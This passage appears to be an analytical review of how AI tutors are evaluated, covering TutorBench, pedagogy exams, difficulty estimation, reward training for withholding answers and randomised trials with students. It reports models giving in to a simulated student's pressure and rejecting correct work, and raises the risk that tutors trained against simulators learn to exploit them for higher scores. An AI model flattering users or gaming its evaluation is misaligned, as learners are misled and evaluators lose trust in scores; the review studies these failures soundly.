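In the standard deviation example, the positive weights add up to 6, so the reply that earned all 6 points scores 100%, and the one that also revealed the answer scores 1/6, or 17%. A clearly formatted hint that withholds the answer but never mentions the square root also scores 17%, so leaving out one explanation here lowers the score as much as giving the answer away.

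The current leaderboard has 27 entries. The table shows some of them, with margins of error of about one point either way.

| Model | TutorBench score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.1% |
| GPT-5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.1 (thinking) | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 56.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 49.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 53.7% |
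| Muse Spark | 68.6% |

GPT-5 scored 19 points higher than GPT-4o on TutorBench. The gap is almost as large on the situations without images (57.0% against 39.1%), so better handwriting reading doesn't explain most of it. GPT-5 is also far better at solving problems, so in this comparison the stronger solver was clearly the better tutor by the benchmark's standards.

OpenAI's later models barely improved on GPT-5, and Google's later models scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's models improved by only four points from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark scored 12 points higher than the next-best model.

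Exam scores rose a great deal in the same period. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues, 2025) put the best scores in mid-2025 at just over 85% on GPQA Diamond and about 21% on Humanity's Last Exam. The best scores are now about 96% on GPQA Diamond and above 55% on Humanity's Last Exam, even without tools. Most of the models with those scores are too new for the TutorBench leaderboard, but GPT-5.4 Pro is on it and also has a FrontierMath score. In July 2025, a month before GPT-5 came out, the best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 was about 5%. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 private problems, or 38%. On TutorBench it beat GPT-5 by 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error.

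Range restriction can't fully explain the flat tutoring scores, because the models' FrontierMath scores are far apart. It is more likely that tutoring scores levelled off, as the argument about checking a student's work predicts, because leading models could already do most high-school science and mathematics in 2025. But the way Scale AI built the benchmark could also explain the flat scores.

### Could the benchmark itself explain the flat scores?

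Scale AI kept only situations in which at least three of five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick) scored below 50%. As with Humanity's Last Exam, this kind of filter lowers scores most for the models used to do the filtering, so newer models should have an advantage. But Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The filter may still have narrowed the gaps between scores in another way. Models are likely to fail a situation if its rubric requires something few tutors would think to include, so the filter would keep many such situations. A stronger model would be no better at guessing what the expert had in mind in those situations. Muse Spark's score shows that scores aren't capped in the mid-50s, but not whether Muse Spark teaches better or just covers more of the points experts tend to list.

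The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, is another possible cause, because grading mistakes push scores closer together. If it misjudged 15% of the criteria a model met and 15% of those it didn't, a model that truly meets 55% of the criteria would score 53.5%, and one that meets 75% would score 67.5%. Random mistakes could therefore shrink a real improvement of 20 points to 14, but not hide it entirely. There is no obvious sign that the judge favours Claude models, which trailed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro when the benchmark came out.

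A more serious problem is that the rubrics reward material the prompts don't explicitly ask for. Scale AI labels such criteria "implicit", and they make up 3,783 of its 15,220 criteria, about a quarter. In the standard deviation example, the prompt asks for a hint towards the next step. The sample reply sends the student back to check the mean, an early step in the calculation, but the criterion worth 5 points is about the square root, the last step.

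Scale AI tested ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI designed with teachers to promote deeper learning. It scored 46.9%, compared with 55.3% for GPT-5 when Scale AI ran it directly. In one example, a student trying to find the shape of a prism with the smallest surface area asked what went wrong. The student had mistakenly doubled the perimeter of the base and had also expanded 2*a* + 2(*a* + 6) + 2(5) as 4*a* + 16 instead of 4*a* + 22. Study mode explained that the perimeter shouldn't be doubled, asked the student to work out the correct one, and waited. GPT-5 corrected both mistakes and solved the whole problem, giving a final answer of about 4.91.

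GPT-5 met six of the eight criteria and study mode met one. The rubric requires the final answer, which study mode would have reached only after the student replied. Srinivasa and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is unsuited to partial replies like study mode's. MathTutorBench's reward model, though, would probably have scored study mode's question higher than a full solution. Ai2, a nonprofit AI research institute, similarly argues that most tutoring benchmarks tend to reward one behaviour, such as never giving the answer, when the right choice depends on what the student needs at that moment.

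Study mode deserved some of its low marks, though, because a tutor has to catch mistakes as well as ask good questions. One student who had to calculate how far an elk's weight was from a prediction rounded too early and got about 10 kilograms instead of 8.13. Study mode called the solution solid and accurate, while GPT-5 found the mistake.

The 8.4-point gap between study mode and GPT-5 is larger than the gaps between successive leading models from the same company. If newer models answer more briefly, or stop more often to let the student respond, their scores could stay flat even as their tutoring improved, but the leaderboard alone can't show whether this happened.

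Models seldom offer examples, analogies or alternative solutions, a weakness Scale AI stresses, but this lowers their scores less than it might seem. The ten best models of 2025 met only 33% of the criteria for examples and analogies and 42% of those for alternative solutions, but just 548 of the 15,220 criteria concern these skills. If all the criteria counted equally, meeting all 548 would raise the average score by only about two points. Many more criteria cover whether the tutor points out what the student got right or wrong, and the models met only a little over half of those. In the prism example, GPT-5 gave the correct expansion but lost marks for not saying that the student had misapplied the distributive property. This suggests that models lose many of these marks by leaving out feedback they could have given.

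The overall score also doesn't show large differences between tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66% for assessing students' work, while Claude Opus 4 with thinking scored 46%. Claude did better at giving hints, scoring 59% to Gemini's 50%. A school that mainly wanted hints would have chosen the wrong model by following the leaderboard.

### An exam about teaching

Lelièvre and colleagues at Fab Inc and AI-for-Education.org built the Pedagogy Benchmark from exams that help decide teachers' promotion in Chile. It has 920 multiple-choice questions on general teaching and 223 on special educational needs. In one question, a preschool teacher wants evidence that children can describe properties of natural things. The correct answer is a child who rubs some seeds and says "Prickly", not one who draws stones or collects leaves.

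The 97 models' scores on the general questions ranged from 28% for Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, to 89% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of the top scorers reason before they answer. Stronger models therefore knew more about teaching, or were at least better at answering questions about it. The estimated average for Chilean teachers, based on their results on the full exams, is about 50%.

The researchers checked the questions that nearly all of an initial group of 36 models had missed, about a tenth of the total, and removed them after finding flaws such as ambiguous wording or several correct answers. This made high scores easier to reach. TutorBench instead kept the situations that models did badly on, which lowers scores. The gap between 89% on the first benchmark and 56% on TutorBench therefore doesn't show that models know how to teach but can't do it.

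The two benchmarks can still be compared by how they rank models.

| Model | Pedagogy Benchmark | TutorBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 55.7% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 52.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 87.4% | 49.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.7% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.3% | 36.1% |

The models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. So a multiple-choice exam can predict TutorBench scores quite well, at least across models this far apart. The questions may not have to be about teaching, because a general science exam might well produce the same order. The first three models are within 1.4 points of each other on the Pedagogy Benchmark, which is too close to rank them reliably.

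Training for tutoring didn't help on this exam. LearnLM 1.5 Pro, the version of Gemini that Google trained to tutor, scored 77.3%, one point below GPT-4o, but it scored 14 points above GPT-4o on MathTutorBench with the short prompt. Knowing which teaching strategy is the correct answer on an exam is apparently a different skill from using one without being told to.

### Ratings by human experts

Human experts could avoid some of the problems with model judges. Lelièvre and colleagues describe a Google study in which education experts played students, talked to two models side by side, and chose the better tutor. Other experts rated the conversations. The study needed 395 experts, too many to repeat it for every new model. Google was also testing its own Gemini models, so a result in Gemini's favour would be more convincing from an independent tester.

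*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* compared models' replies with those of human tutors and found that larger models generally did better. But in a small preliminary test of eleven models with 4 to 120 billion parameters, a model's family and how its developers trained it to follow instructions seemed to predict its tutoring scores better than its size did. The test used 17 scenarios from a robot-programming course, and the models mostly did well on vocabulary and tone but had trouble withholding answers.

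## Tests of the separate skills that tutoring needs

A single tutoring score combines skills that may have little to do with one another. A model can have a friendly tone but give away the answer, or catch every mistake but fail to predict which problems a student will find hard. Researchers have tested several of these skills separately, and the ability to solve problems seems to matter much more for some than for others.

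### Knowing what students find hard

A tutor who picks the next practice problem has to estimate how hard the student will find it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested 21 models on this skill. The questions came from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and the verbal and mathematics parts of the SAT, the American college admission test. Their difficulty was known from real test takers. Each model saw each question with its correct answer and estimated how difficult it was. The researchers calculated Spearman's correlation between these estimates and the real difficulties.

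GPT-5's correlation averaged 0.34 across the four exams. GPT-4.1, an older model that solved fewer of the questions, had the highest average of all the models, 0.44. Combining the best 14 models' estimates raised the correlation on SAT mathematics from 0.56 to 0.66, but on the medical exam, adding weaker models worsened the combined estimate almost immediately.

In Li and colleagues' tables, models that solved more questions were much better at judging difficulty, with a correlation of about 0.90 across all 21 models. Among the nine models that solved more than 90% of the questions, the correlation was only 0.17. Solving ability clearly separates Llama 2 from GPT-4.1, but not GPT-4.1 from GPT-5. These results suggest a more complicated relationship than the paper's conclusion that being good at solving problems often gets in the way of judging their difficulty.

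When the models misjudged students, they mostly overestimated them. Their own mistakes were no better a guide to what students find hard, because the models made so few. For 70% of the medical questions in the hardest third for people, more than 90% of the models answered correctly.

Li and colleagues tried to fix this by telling models to act as weak students, but the models' scores usually changed by less than a percentage point. GPT-5 solved 92% of the SAT mathematics questions without a role and 91% when told to act as a student with limited mastery. Averaging GPT-5's difficulty estimates over several such roles raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.47, but the researchers think this only averaged out noise.

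Role-play worked much better in *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which used 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the NAEP, a US government assessment that records how many students nationwide get each question right. For each question, a model played a class of 300 students at four skill levels, and the researchers counted the correct answers. With three of Google's Gemma models combined, the simulated success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.75 in fourth grade, 0.76 in eighth and 0.82 in twelfth. When the researchers asked models directly what share of students would succeed, the correlations were close to zero.

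Two differences may explain why the studies disagree about role-play. Acquaye and colleagues told the models in detail what students at each level can do, while Li and colleagues deliberately left that to the model. The Gemma models were also weaker; the two Gemma 2 models solved between 72% and 74% of the questions. Llama 3.3 70B solved 92% and simulated classes poorly, perhaps because it still answered correctly when playing weaker students. But being weaker isn't enough to make a model simulate students well. Llama 3.1 8B solved 81%, about as many as the largest Gemma model, and its correlations were only 0.42 to 0.44.

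Even in the successful classes, the simulated students' most common wrong answer matched that of real students on only 31% to 47% of the questions. On a question with three wrong answers, picking one at random would match a third of the time. A model could therefore help a teacher order exercises by difficulty without being able to identify why students fail the hard ones, and a tutor needs to know both which exercises are hard and why students fail them.

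Newer models may be somewhat better at judging difficulty. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) report a correlation of 0.44 for Claude Opus 5 on medical licensing questions, compared with 0.36 for GPT-5 and 0.25 for the best system in a 2024 contest. The Opus 5 figure comes from 201 questions and could easily be off by 0.1, so its lead over GPT-5 is uncertain.

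Xiong and colleagues also found that models judge difficulty better when they compare two questions than when they rate each one separately. With comparisons, Gemma 4 31B, a model small enough for a university to run itself, reached 0.42 on the medical questions used for development, up from 0.35, and beat two models with about four times as many parameters.

### Thinking like a beginner

Difficulty estimates concern whole groups of students, but a tutor also has to follow one student's reasoning from step to step. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) used recordings of ten students thinking aloud as they solved chemistry problems with tutoring software. The problems were about how much of one substance a reaction produces from another. At 630 points in the recordings, GPT-4.1 received what a student had just said and had to continue as a novice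 would.

The continuations were long, tidy and close to complete solutions. After one student had said only "Two atoms", GPT-4.1 reconstructed the whole problem and worked through it. After another had asked for a second hint, it explained how to convert moles of hydrogen to moles of glucose. Giving the model more information, including the problem and the software's feedback, made its continuations even more coherent, while real students kept jumping from one thought to another.

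The researchers also asked GPT-4.1 how likely the student was to get the next step right. Students succeeded on about 36% of the steps, but the model's average estimate was 69%, or 83% when it had more information. The estimates were also little better than chance at predicting which steps would go wrong. In pairs of one correct and one incorrect step, GPT-4.1 gave the correct step the higher estimate 53% of the time, or 57% with the extra information. A tutor that relied on these estimates would often move on before the student was ready.

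This looks like the expert blind spot of human teachers, but knowing too much chemistry probably isn't the whole cause, because WizardLM-2-7B, a much smaller model, gave even higher estimates, averaging 82% and 91%. The form of the question also mattered. When GPT-4.1 had to answer yes or no instead of giving a probability, it predicted success on 42% of the steps, which is much closer to the truth, but it was still poor at identifying which steps students would get right. The study covers only ten students and one subject, and GPT-4.1 is now an old model.

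### Judging work and standing by the judgement

In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) tested how thirteen models deal with a student familiar to engineering teachers, one who has the right answer but is sure it's wrong. The 200 problems concern trusses, which are frames of straight bars joined at the ends, as in a railway bridge. The student has to work out the force in a bar and whether the load stretches or squeezes it.

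Each model first solved the problems. Then it received a correct worked solution from a simulated student, who insisted that friends, the professor and the answer key all had a different result, and demanded to know where the mistake was. The model passed only if it said the work was correct and named no faulty step. In two further tests, the solution contained one error, and the student only asked whether the work was right.

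The models solved 64.5% to 97.0% of the problems, and six solved more than 90%. They confirmed correct work in 46.5% to 98.5% of cases. The table shows the five models whose GPQA Diamond scores OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Truss problems solved | Correct work confirmed under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | 93.0% | 89.5% |
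| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 86.0% | 92.5% |

Across these five models, the GPQA score correlates at about 0.2 with confirming correct work, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. GPT-5.6 Sol solved more truss problems than Claude Fable 5.1 but gave in to the student about three times as often.

A model might reject correct work because it can't do the problem rather than because it is giving in, so Apostolakis and colleagues looked only at problems a model had already solved. Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution to 1.6% of these, and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.5%. GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, rejected half. The two Gemini models differ by three points at solving the problems (95.0% and 92.0%) but by 28 points at confirming correct work, so a company can apparently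 change this tendency a lot with little change in solving ability.

Some of the rejections may have had causes other than yielding to pressure. Nobody asked the models about correct work in a neutral tone, so the results can't distinguish a model that doubts everything from one that yields to pressure. The student also cites an answer key, which might make a sensible human tutor hesitate. Each model had one try per problem, and the models ran with different amounts of reasoning. Still, these details can't easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 1.6% and 50%.

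All the models found mistakes easily, identifying the wrong step in 90% to 100% of the flawed solutions. GPT-5.6 Luna solved only 64.5% of the problems, yet it found 91% of the errors in one of the two tests. This is weak evidence against the idea that checking work is harder than doing it, because these solutions were easy to check. They were typed, split into numbered steps and illustrated with force diagrams, and they had only two kinds of error, one always in step 1 and the other nearly always in step 2. Messier work is harder to check. On MathTutorBench, the small model Qwen2.5-7B solved 87% of the problems but scored only 0.39 out of 1 for locating students' mistakes.

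### Adapting to the learner

Good tutoring software adapts its help to what the student has just done. Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, tested whether language models do the same. Their 75 scenarios came from sessions in which parents helped their children solve equations with a program called Lynnette. A model received the equation, the child's correct and incorrect steps, the hints so far, the next step Lynnette recommended, and the skill that step required. It then suggested what the parent might say.

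The researchers removed one of these five pieces of information at a time. If a model uses the child's mistakes, its advice should change when they are removed. The researchers gave three models six versions of each of 75 scenarios, which produced 1,350 replies. A separate program turned each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so the researchers could measure how different two replies were.

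Only one of the fifteen combinations of model and missing information had a significant effect. Llama 3 70B's advice changed when it wasn't given the child's mistakes. Fifteen tests at the usual 5% threshold will more likely than not produce at least one such result by chance, so even this is weak evidence of adaptation.

The test was also very strict. To decide how large a difference to expect by chance, Borchers and Shou shuffled all the replies and compared random pairs, most of which were about different scenarios. Removing the hints, for example, therefore counted as an effect only if it changed the advice more than switching to another scenario would. In most of the fifteen tests, the replies were closer together than the shuffled ones, as one would expect if the model's replies at least stayed on the right equation. So the study doesn't show that the models ignored the child.

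The replies do differ in style. When a child was stuck on 4*x* − 2 = 6, Llama 3 8B suggested asking what the child would do next, while GPT-4o suggested a reminder that adding or subtracting can cancel a constant. An automatic grader, built for training human tutors, approved 68% of the smallest model's responses to errors and 55% of GPT-4o's, though the margins of error overlap. The smallest model also gave the required three suggestions only about a third of the time. The grader checks only for open questions and praise, so it can't judge whether GPT-4o's more specific help is better for a particular child. All three models date from 2024.

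### Training a model to hold back

If models give away answers because developers reward them for answers, then a different reward should produce a different tutor. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, tried this with Qwen2.5-7B. The model tutored a simulated student, Llama 3.1 8B, through thousands of mathematics problems that the student could solve at most 60% of the time. After each conversation the student tried the problem several times, and another model judged whether the tutor had been helpful and had kept the solution back. The reward for the whole conversation was

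$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + \lambda\,(r_{\text{ped}} - 1)$$

where *r*<sub>sol</sub> is the share of the student's attempts that were correct, *r*<sub>ped</sub> is 1 if every judgement was favourable and 0 otherwise, and λ is the penalty for bad teaching.

Suppose a student succeeds in 60% of attempts after good hints and always succeeds when told the answer. Without a penalty, the average reward is 1.00 for telling the answer and 0.60 for hinting, so the model learns to tell. With a penalty of λ = 0.75 for telling, the reward for telling drops to 1.00 − 0.75 = 0.25, while the average reward for hinting stays at 0.60.

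The table shows the results on 500 new problems, with a model from a different family judging leakage.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's solve rate (points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7 | 61.0% |
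| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

The larger Qwen model is better at solving problems than the untrained small one, and it gave away solutions about twice as often. This fits the argument that models trained to produce answers tend to give them away. The tutoring model LearnLM almost never leaked a solution, but its student hardly improved. The small model trained with λ = 0.5 leaked less than its untrained version and its student improved more, so a developer can sometimes achieve both.

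The rise in the solve rate is a kind of assisted performance, because the student answers the same problem it has just discussed and can still see the conversation. Copying a leaked answer also counts as success. The trade-off in the table is therefore partly a result of how the solve rate is measured.

Training a model to teach usually reduces its ability to solve problems, but the size of the loss depends on the method and can be close to zero. A version trained with a stricter form of the penalty lost 0.6 points on MMLU, 0.7 on the word problems of GSM8K and 1.8 on the harder MATH500. When that version could also plan its replies privately, it gained 1.4 points on MATH500. Other versions lost more on MathTutorBench, where the share of problems solved fell from 87% to 79% with λ = 0.75 and to 83% with λ = 1.25. By comparison, training the same model to imitate the conversations that the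 judges had approved lowered its score by about seven points on GSM8K and nine on MATH500.

Holding back answers was also a separate skill from diagnosing mistakes. On MathTutorBench, training with λ = 1.25 raised the scaffolding score from 37% to 57%, while the score for locating mistakes fell from 0.39 to 0.35.

### Deciding whether to speak at all

A tutor can also do harm by helping too much. In an example from *DICE*, a student has to find the cost of printing and binding ten copies of a 400-page manuscript, with 8% tax. The student correctly answers 270 dollars, but the tutoring model SocraticLM replies that the student seems to have left out the tax. The student changes the answer to 250 and works back to 270 after several more exchanges, and SocraticLM then says there may still be a mistake.

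*DICE* traces this to the training data. The people and models who write example tutoring conversations usually know the correct answer and the planned next step, so there always seems to be something to say. To test whether speaking helps, the researchers compared what a simulated student did after each kind of help with what it did after a simple acknowledgement. They defined the value of an action *a* in a situation *x* as

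$$IV(x,a) = \mu(x,a) - \mu(x,a_0)$$

where μ is the student's average progress, as scored by a judge from 0 to 1, and *a*<sub>0</sub> means accepting the student's step and moving on. If a hint leads to average progress of 0.6 and moving on leads to 0.7, the hint has a value of −0.1. Nearly half of the interventions in the data had a value of zero or less.

The researchers then trained a model to choose an action before writing anything. It could accept the student's step, repair the arithmetic, give a conceptual hint, answer a question, ask for a justification or return to the current goal. Training gave more weight to interventions that had proved useful. In the main test, a tutor had 20 turns to lead a simulated student through an easy, a medium and a hard problem. With an ordinary instruction to teach by asking questions, Qwen2.5-7B got the student through all three in 21.6% of sessions,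 and its rate of needless intervention was 88%. When the trained model decided when Qwen2.5-7B should speak, the completion rate rose to 56.4% and the rate of needless intervention fell to 2.8%.

This is a large improvement for a model whose knowledge of mathematics stayed about the same. But the full system also had an advantage that few tutors have, a checker that compared a student's work with the reference answer before the system accepted it. Without the checker, the system's rate of accepting wrong final answers rose from zero to 29%. A tutor helping with homework has no answer key and has to work out whether the student is right. So, at least for a small model, knowing when to keep quiet still depends on being able to solve the problem.

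### What simulated students can and cannot show

Both training studies depend on a simulated student. This lets researchers return to the same moment in a conversation, try a hint, a question and silence, and compare the results, which is impossible with people. Simulation can also reveal faults in the tutor, because a model that gives away nine solutions in ten to a simulated student will probably give away about as many to a real one.

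Claims about the student's progress are less secure. A strong model that plays a weak student keeps its knowledge, as the failed role-play showed. The small model that plays the student in *DICE* really can't solve most of the problems, but it may fail for reasons unrelated to a child's. *StudentSim* (2026) cites measurements showing that simulated students differ systematically from real ones in their success rates and errors. It proposes training each simulator on one real learner's records and testing it on that learner's other records. Even then, nobody knows how the learner would have responded to a hint they never received.

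*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers must specify what a simulated learner knows and how teaching should change that knowledge. Most tests leave out the second part. The model that plays the student doesn't change during a session, and whatever it has "learned" is text it can reread. It can't forget the lesson a few days later, and it never gets bored or gives up. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) reports that few researchers check how realistic their simulators are.

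Adak and colleagues point out a further risk when the same kind of simulator both trains and tests a tutor. The tutor can become good at handling errors that no real student makes, or rely on simulated students recovering from confusion faster than real ones do, and either habit will raise its test score. Dinucu-Jianu's team used different judges for training and testing, but the same simulated student.

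## Experiments that give people different models

Researchers can avoid the problems of simulated students by recruiting real people. They assign each person a model at random, keep the rest of the session the same, and measure what people learn or achieve. If exam scores predict tutoring ability, people given higher-scoring models should learn or achieve more.

Few studies give people different models, mainly because participants are expensive and their results vary a lot. Each model needs its own group of participants, often hundreds. Chang, Anderson and Hofman dropped GPT-4o-mini from *ChatBench* (2025) after a pilot to collect more answers for each of the two remaining models. The results also go out of date quickly. *StudentBench* collected its data over two months in summer 2026, and by the time it came out in September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released newer models.

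### Thirteen AI tutors and a graduate admissions test

Northcutt and colleagues work at Handshake AI, part of a careers platform for students. They invited about 70,000 students to join *StudentBench* and analysed 2,469 sessions from 2,383 people. Each session covered either the quantitative or the verbal section of the GRE. Participants took one 27-question test before the hour of tutoring and another after it, both without help, and spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes on the first. Former GRE question writers wrote new questions for both tests, so the questions couldn't have been in the models' training data.

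An AI tutor taught by text chat in 2,139 sessions, and a human tutor taught by video call in 140. In the other 190, a control group watched videos unrelated to the GRE. The human tutors had either written GRE questions professionally or tutored for the exam for at least five years. Each section had 13 AI tutors, all with the same short instructions, and 12 of them appeared in both sections. Claude Opus 4.8 counts as two tutors because the researchers ran it both with reasoning switched off and at a very high reasoning setting.

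The table shows the learning gains for both sections together, adjusted for starting scores.

| Tutor (reasoning setting) | Gain in points | 95% interval | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (extra-high) | 16.0 | 13.7–18.4 | 158 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (medium) | 15.7 | 13.4–17.9 | 162 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 15.4 | 13.1–17.8 | 165 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (low) | 14.3 | 11.8–16.7 | 177 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (medium) | 14.1 | 12.0–16.2 | 179 |
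| Claude Opus 4.8 (off) | 13.6 | 11.3–16.0 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 13.5 | 11.1–15.9 | 161 |
| Gemma 4 31B (high) | 13.1 | 10.7–15.5 | 159 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (off) | 13.0 | 10.9–15.0 | 161 |
| Claude Opus 5 (high) | 12.6 | 9.8–15.4 | 153 |
| Kimi K2.6 (medium) | 12.2 | 9.8–14.5 | 161 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (low) | 12.1 | 9.7–14.5 | 168 |
| Human tutors | 14.9 | 12.4–17.3 | 140 |
| Control group | 7.8 | 5.8–9.7 | 190 |

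The control group gained 7.8 points without tutoring, probably because reviewing their mistakes helped and the second test felt familiar. So more than half of a typical AI-tutored student's gain might have happened anyway. No group spent the hour practising alone, so the study can't separate the benefit of a tutor's explanations from that of doing GRE problems. If practice produced most of the benefit, the choice of tutor should make little difference.

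Northcutt and colleagues concluded that AI and human tutoring were statistically equivalent. They estimated that AI-tutored students gained 0.58 points less than human-tutored ones, with a 90% interval from 2.18 less to 1.03 more. They counted any difference smaller than 4.09 points as equivalent, which is generous. Human tutoring beat the videos by about 7 points, so an AI tutor could lose more than half of that advantage and still count as equivalent. However, the whole interval falls well within the 4.09-point limit.

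The human-tutored group is the weak point of this comparison. Only nine human tutors taught in each section, and students who share a tutor don't provide independent evidence. The main analysis allowed for this, but 102 of the 140 human-tutored sessions were linked through shared tutors or repeat participants, which left very little information for estimating the margin of error. The conclusion held when the researchers excluded everyone who had taken both sections, but not in a simpler check that ignored starting scores. In the verbal section alone, AI-tutored students gained about 2.2 points less than human-tutored ones, and the test didn't establish equivalence.

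### Did the stronger solvers teach better?

Northcutt and colleagues didn't compare the gains with exam scores. OpenAI's table of exam scores includes only one of these 12 tutors, Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 scored 93.7% on GPQA Diamond and 73.2% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but its students' average gain ranks tenth. The interval around that gain is the widest of the 12, so its true rank could be near the top.

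Models that cost more to run usually do better on exams, so cost can serve as a rough substitute for exam scores. An average session cost about 7 cents with the small model Gemma 4 31B and $21.24 with GPT-5.5 Pro. Across the 12 tutors, cost and learning gain had a Spearman correlation of 0.38. A positive correlation is what one would expect if stronger models taught better, but with only 12 tutors it would have to exceed about 0.59 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

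Comparing models from the same company removes some of the other differences between them. Students given GPT-5.5 Pro gained 2.7 points more than those given GPT-5.4 mini. Students given Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 2.3 points more than those given Gemma 4 31B, also from Google. Students given Opus 4.8 with extra-high reasoning gained 2.4 points more than those given it with reasoning off. These differences average 2.5 points, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points.

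The apparent evidence that stronger solvers teach better depends on which pairs one chooses, and it's easy to choose a favourable set after seeing the table. Opus 5 is newer than Opus 4.8, so it could reasonably represent Anthropic's stronger tutor instead. The average difference then falls to 1.3 points, within the margin of error. Google's Flash models don't show steady progress either. Students gained 14.3 points with version 3.5, 12.1 with version 3.6 and 14.1 with version 3.7.

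Weaker problem-solving did seem to cause trouble during the sessions. Students could dispute the marking of their practice answers. Those tutored by GPT-5.4 mini disputed about 11% of the quantitative problems they answered, compared with 2.4% across all the AI tutors. A dispute doesn't prove that the tutor was wrong, but the higher rate suggests that GPT-5.4 mini wrote more faulty answer keys. Its students still gained 13.0 points, close to the average for all 12 tutors.

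The subject matter may explain why this did so little visible harm. GRE mathematics goes no further than a second course in high-school algebra, and most of these models can presumably solve nearly all the problems. Being better at solving them would help little at that level, according to the argument about checking students' work. A similar study of graduate physics might find larger differences.

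Stronger models can also be slower, which might hold back their students. GPT-5.5 Pro typically took 31 seconds to reply, and GPT-5.4 mini took 2. In the quantitative sessions, each extra ten seconds of waiting went with about five fewer messages from the student. Students who sent fewer messages solved fewer practice problems, and those who solved fewer problems gained less. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that quick replies help explain how tutors with weak teaching ratings kept up. If each of these links were causal, however, the whole 29-second delay would cost a student only about

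$$\underbrace{2.9\times5.19}_{\text{messages}}\times\underbrace{0.052}_{\text{problems per message}}\times\underbrace{0.562}_{\text{points per problem}}\approx0.4\ \text{points}$$

so speed probably isn't hiding a large advantage for the slower models.

### How large a difference could the study detect?

The 12 tutors' results are close together, and a test for any difference among them found nothing reliable (p = 0.755). How much this tells us depends on how large a difference the study could have found. For two tutors with *n*₁ and *n*₂ students, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, in standard deviations, is

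$$d = (1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 90 students per tutor, *d* is 0.42. The next table uses the study's real group sizes, and each range runs from the value for the two largest groups to the value for the two smallest.

| Sessions included | Students per tutor | Detectable difference (standard deviations) | Detectable difference (points) |
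|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 75–97 | 0.41–0.44 | 6.7–7.4 |
| Verbal | 71–92 | 0.42–0.47 | 6.6–7.3 |
| Both sections | 153–179 | 0.30–0.32 | 4.9–5.2 |

These are large differences. On average, an AI tutor added 6.15 points to what the control group gained. Within one section, then, a tutor would have to beat another by more than the entire average benefit of AI tutoring. With both sections combined, one tutor could add 3.6 points and another 8.7, and the study would still miss the difference about a fifth of the time. (Adjusting for starting scores improves the precision, but only slightly.)

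The calculation also assumes that the researchers chose the two tutors before seeing any results. Comparing all 66 possible pairs requires a stricter standard to avoid false alarms, which raises the smallest detectable difference to about 7.6 points. The best and worst tutors in the study were 3.9 points apart.

Another way to judge the ranking is to ask how much the averages would vary by luck. If all 12 tutors were equally good, their average gains would still have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The actual figure is 1.33. Variances add, so the best estimate of the real spread in teaching quality is

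$$\sqrt{1.33^2-1.2^2}\approx0.6\ \text{points}$$

This estimate is itself uncertain, and the data fit any real spread from zero to about 1.9 points.

Suppose that exam scores predicted teaching quality perfectly, and that the real spread in quality was 0.6 points. The study would still show a correlation of only about 0.45 (0.6/1.33), because most of the differences in its ranking come from luck. With 12 tutors, a correlation that size could easily arise by chance. The study therefore couldn't distinguish a perfect predictor from a useless one, so its flat results don't show that exam scores are irrelevant.

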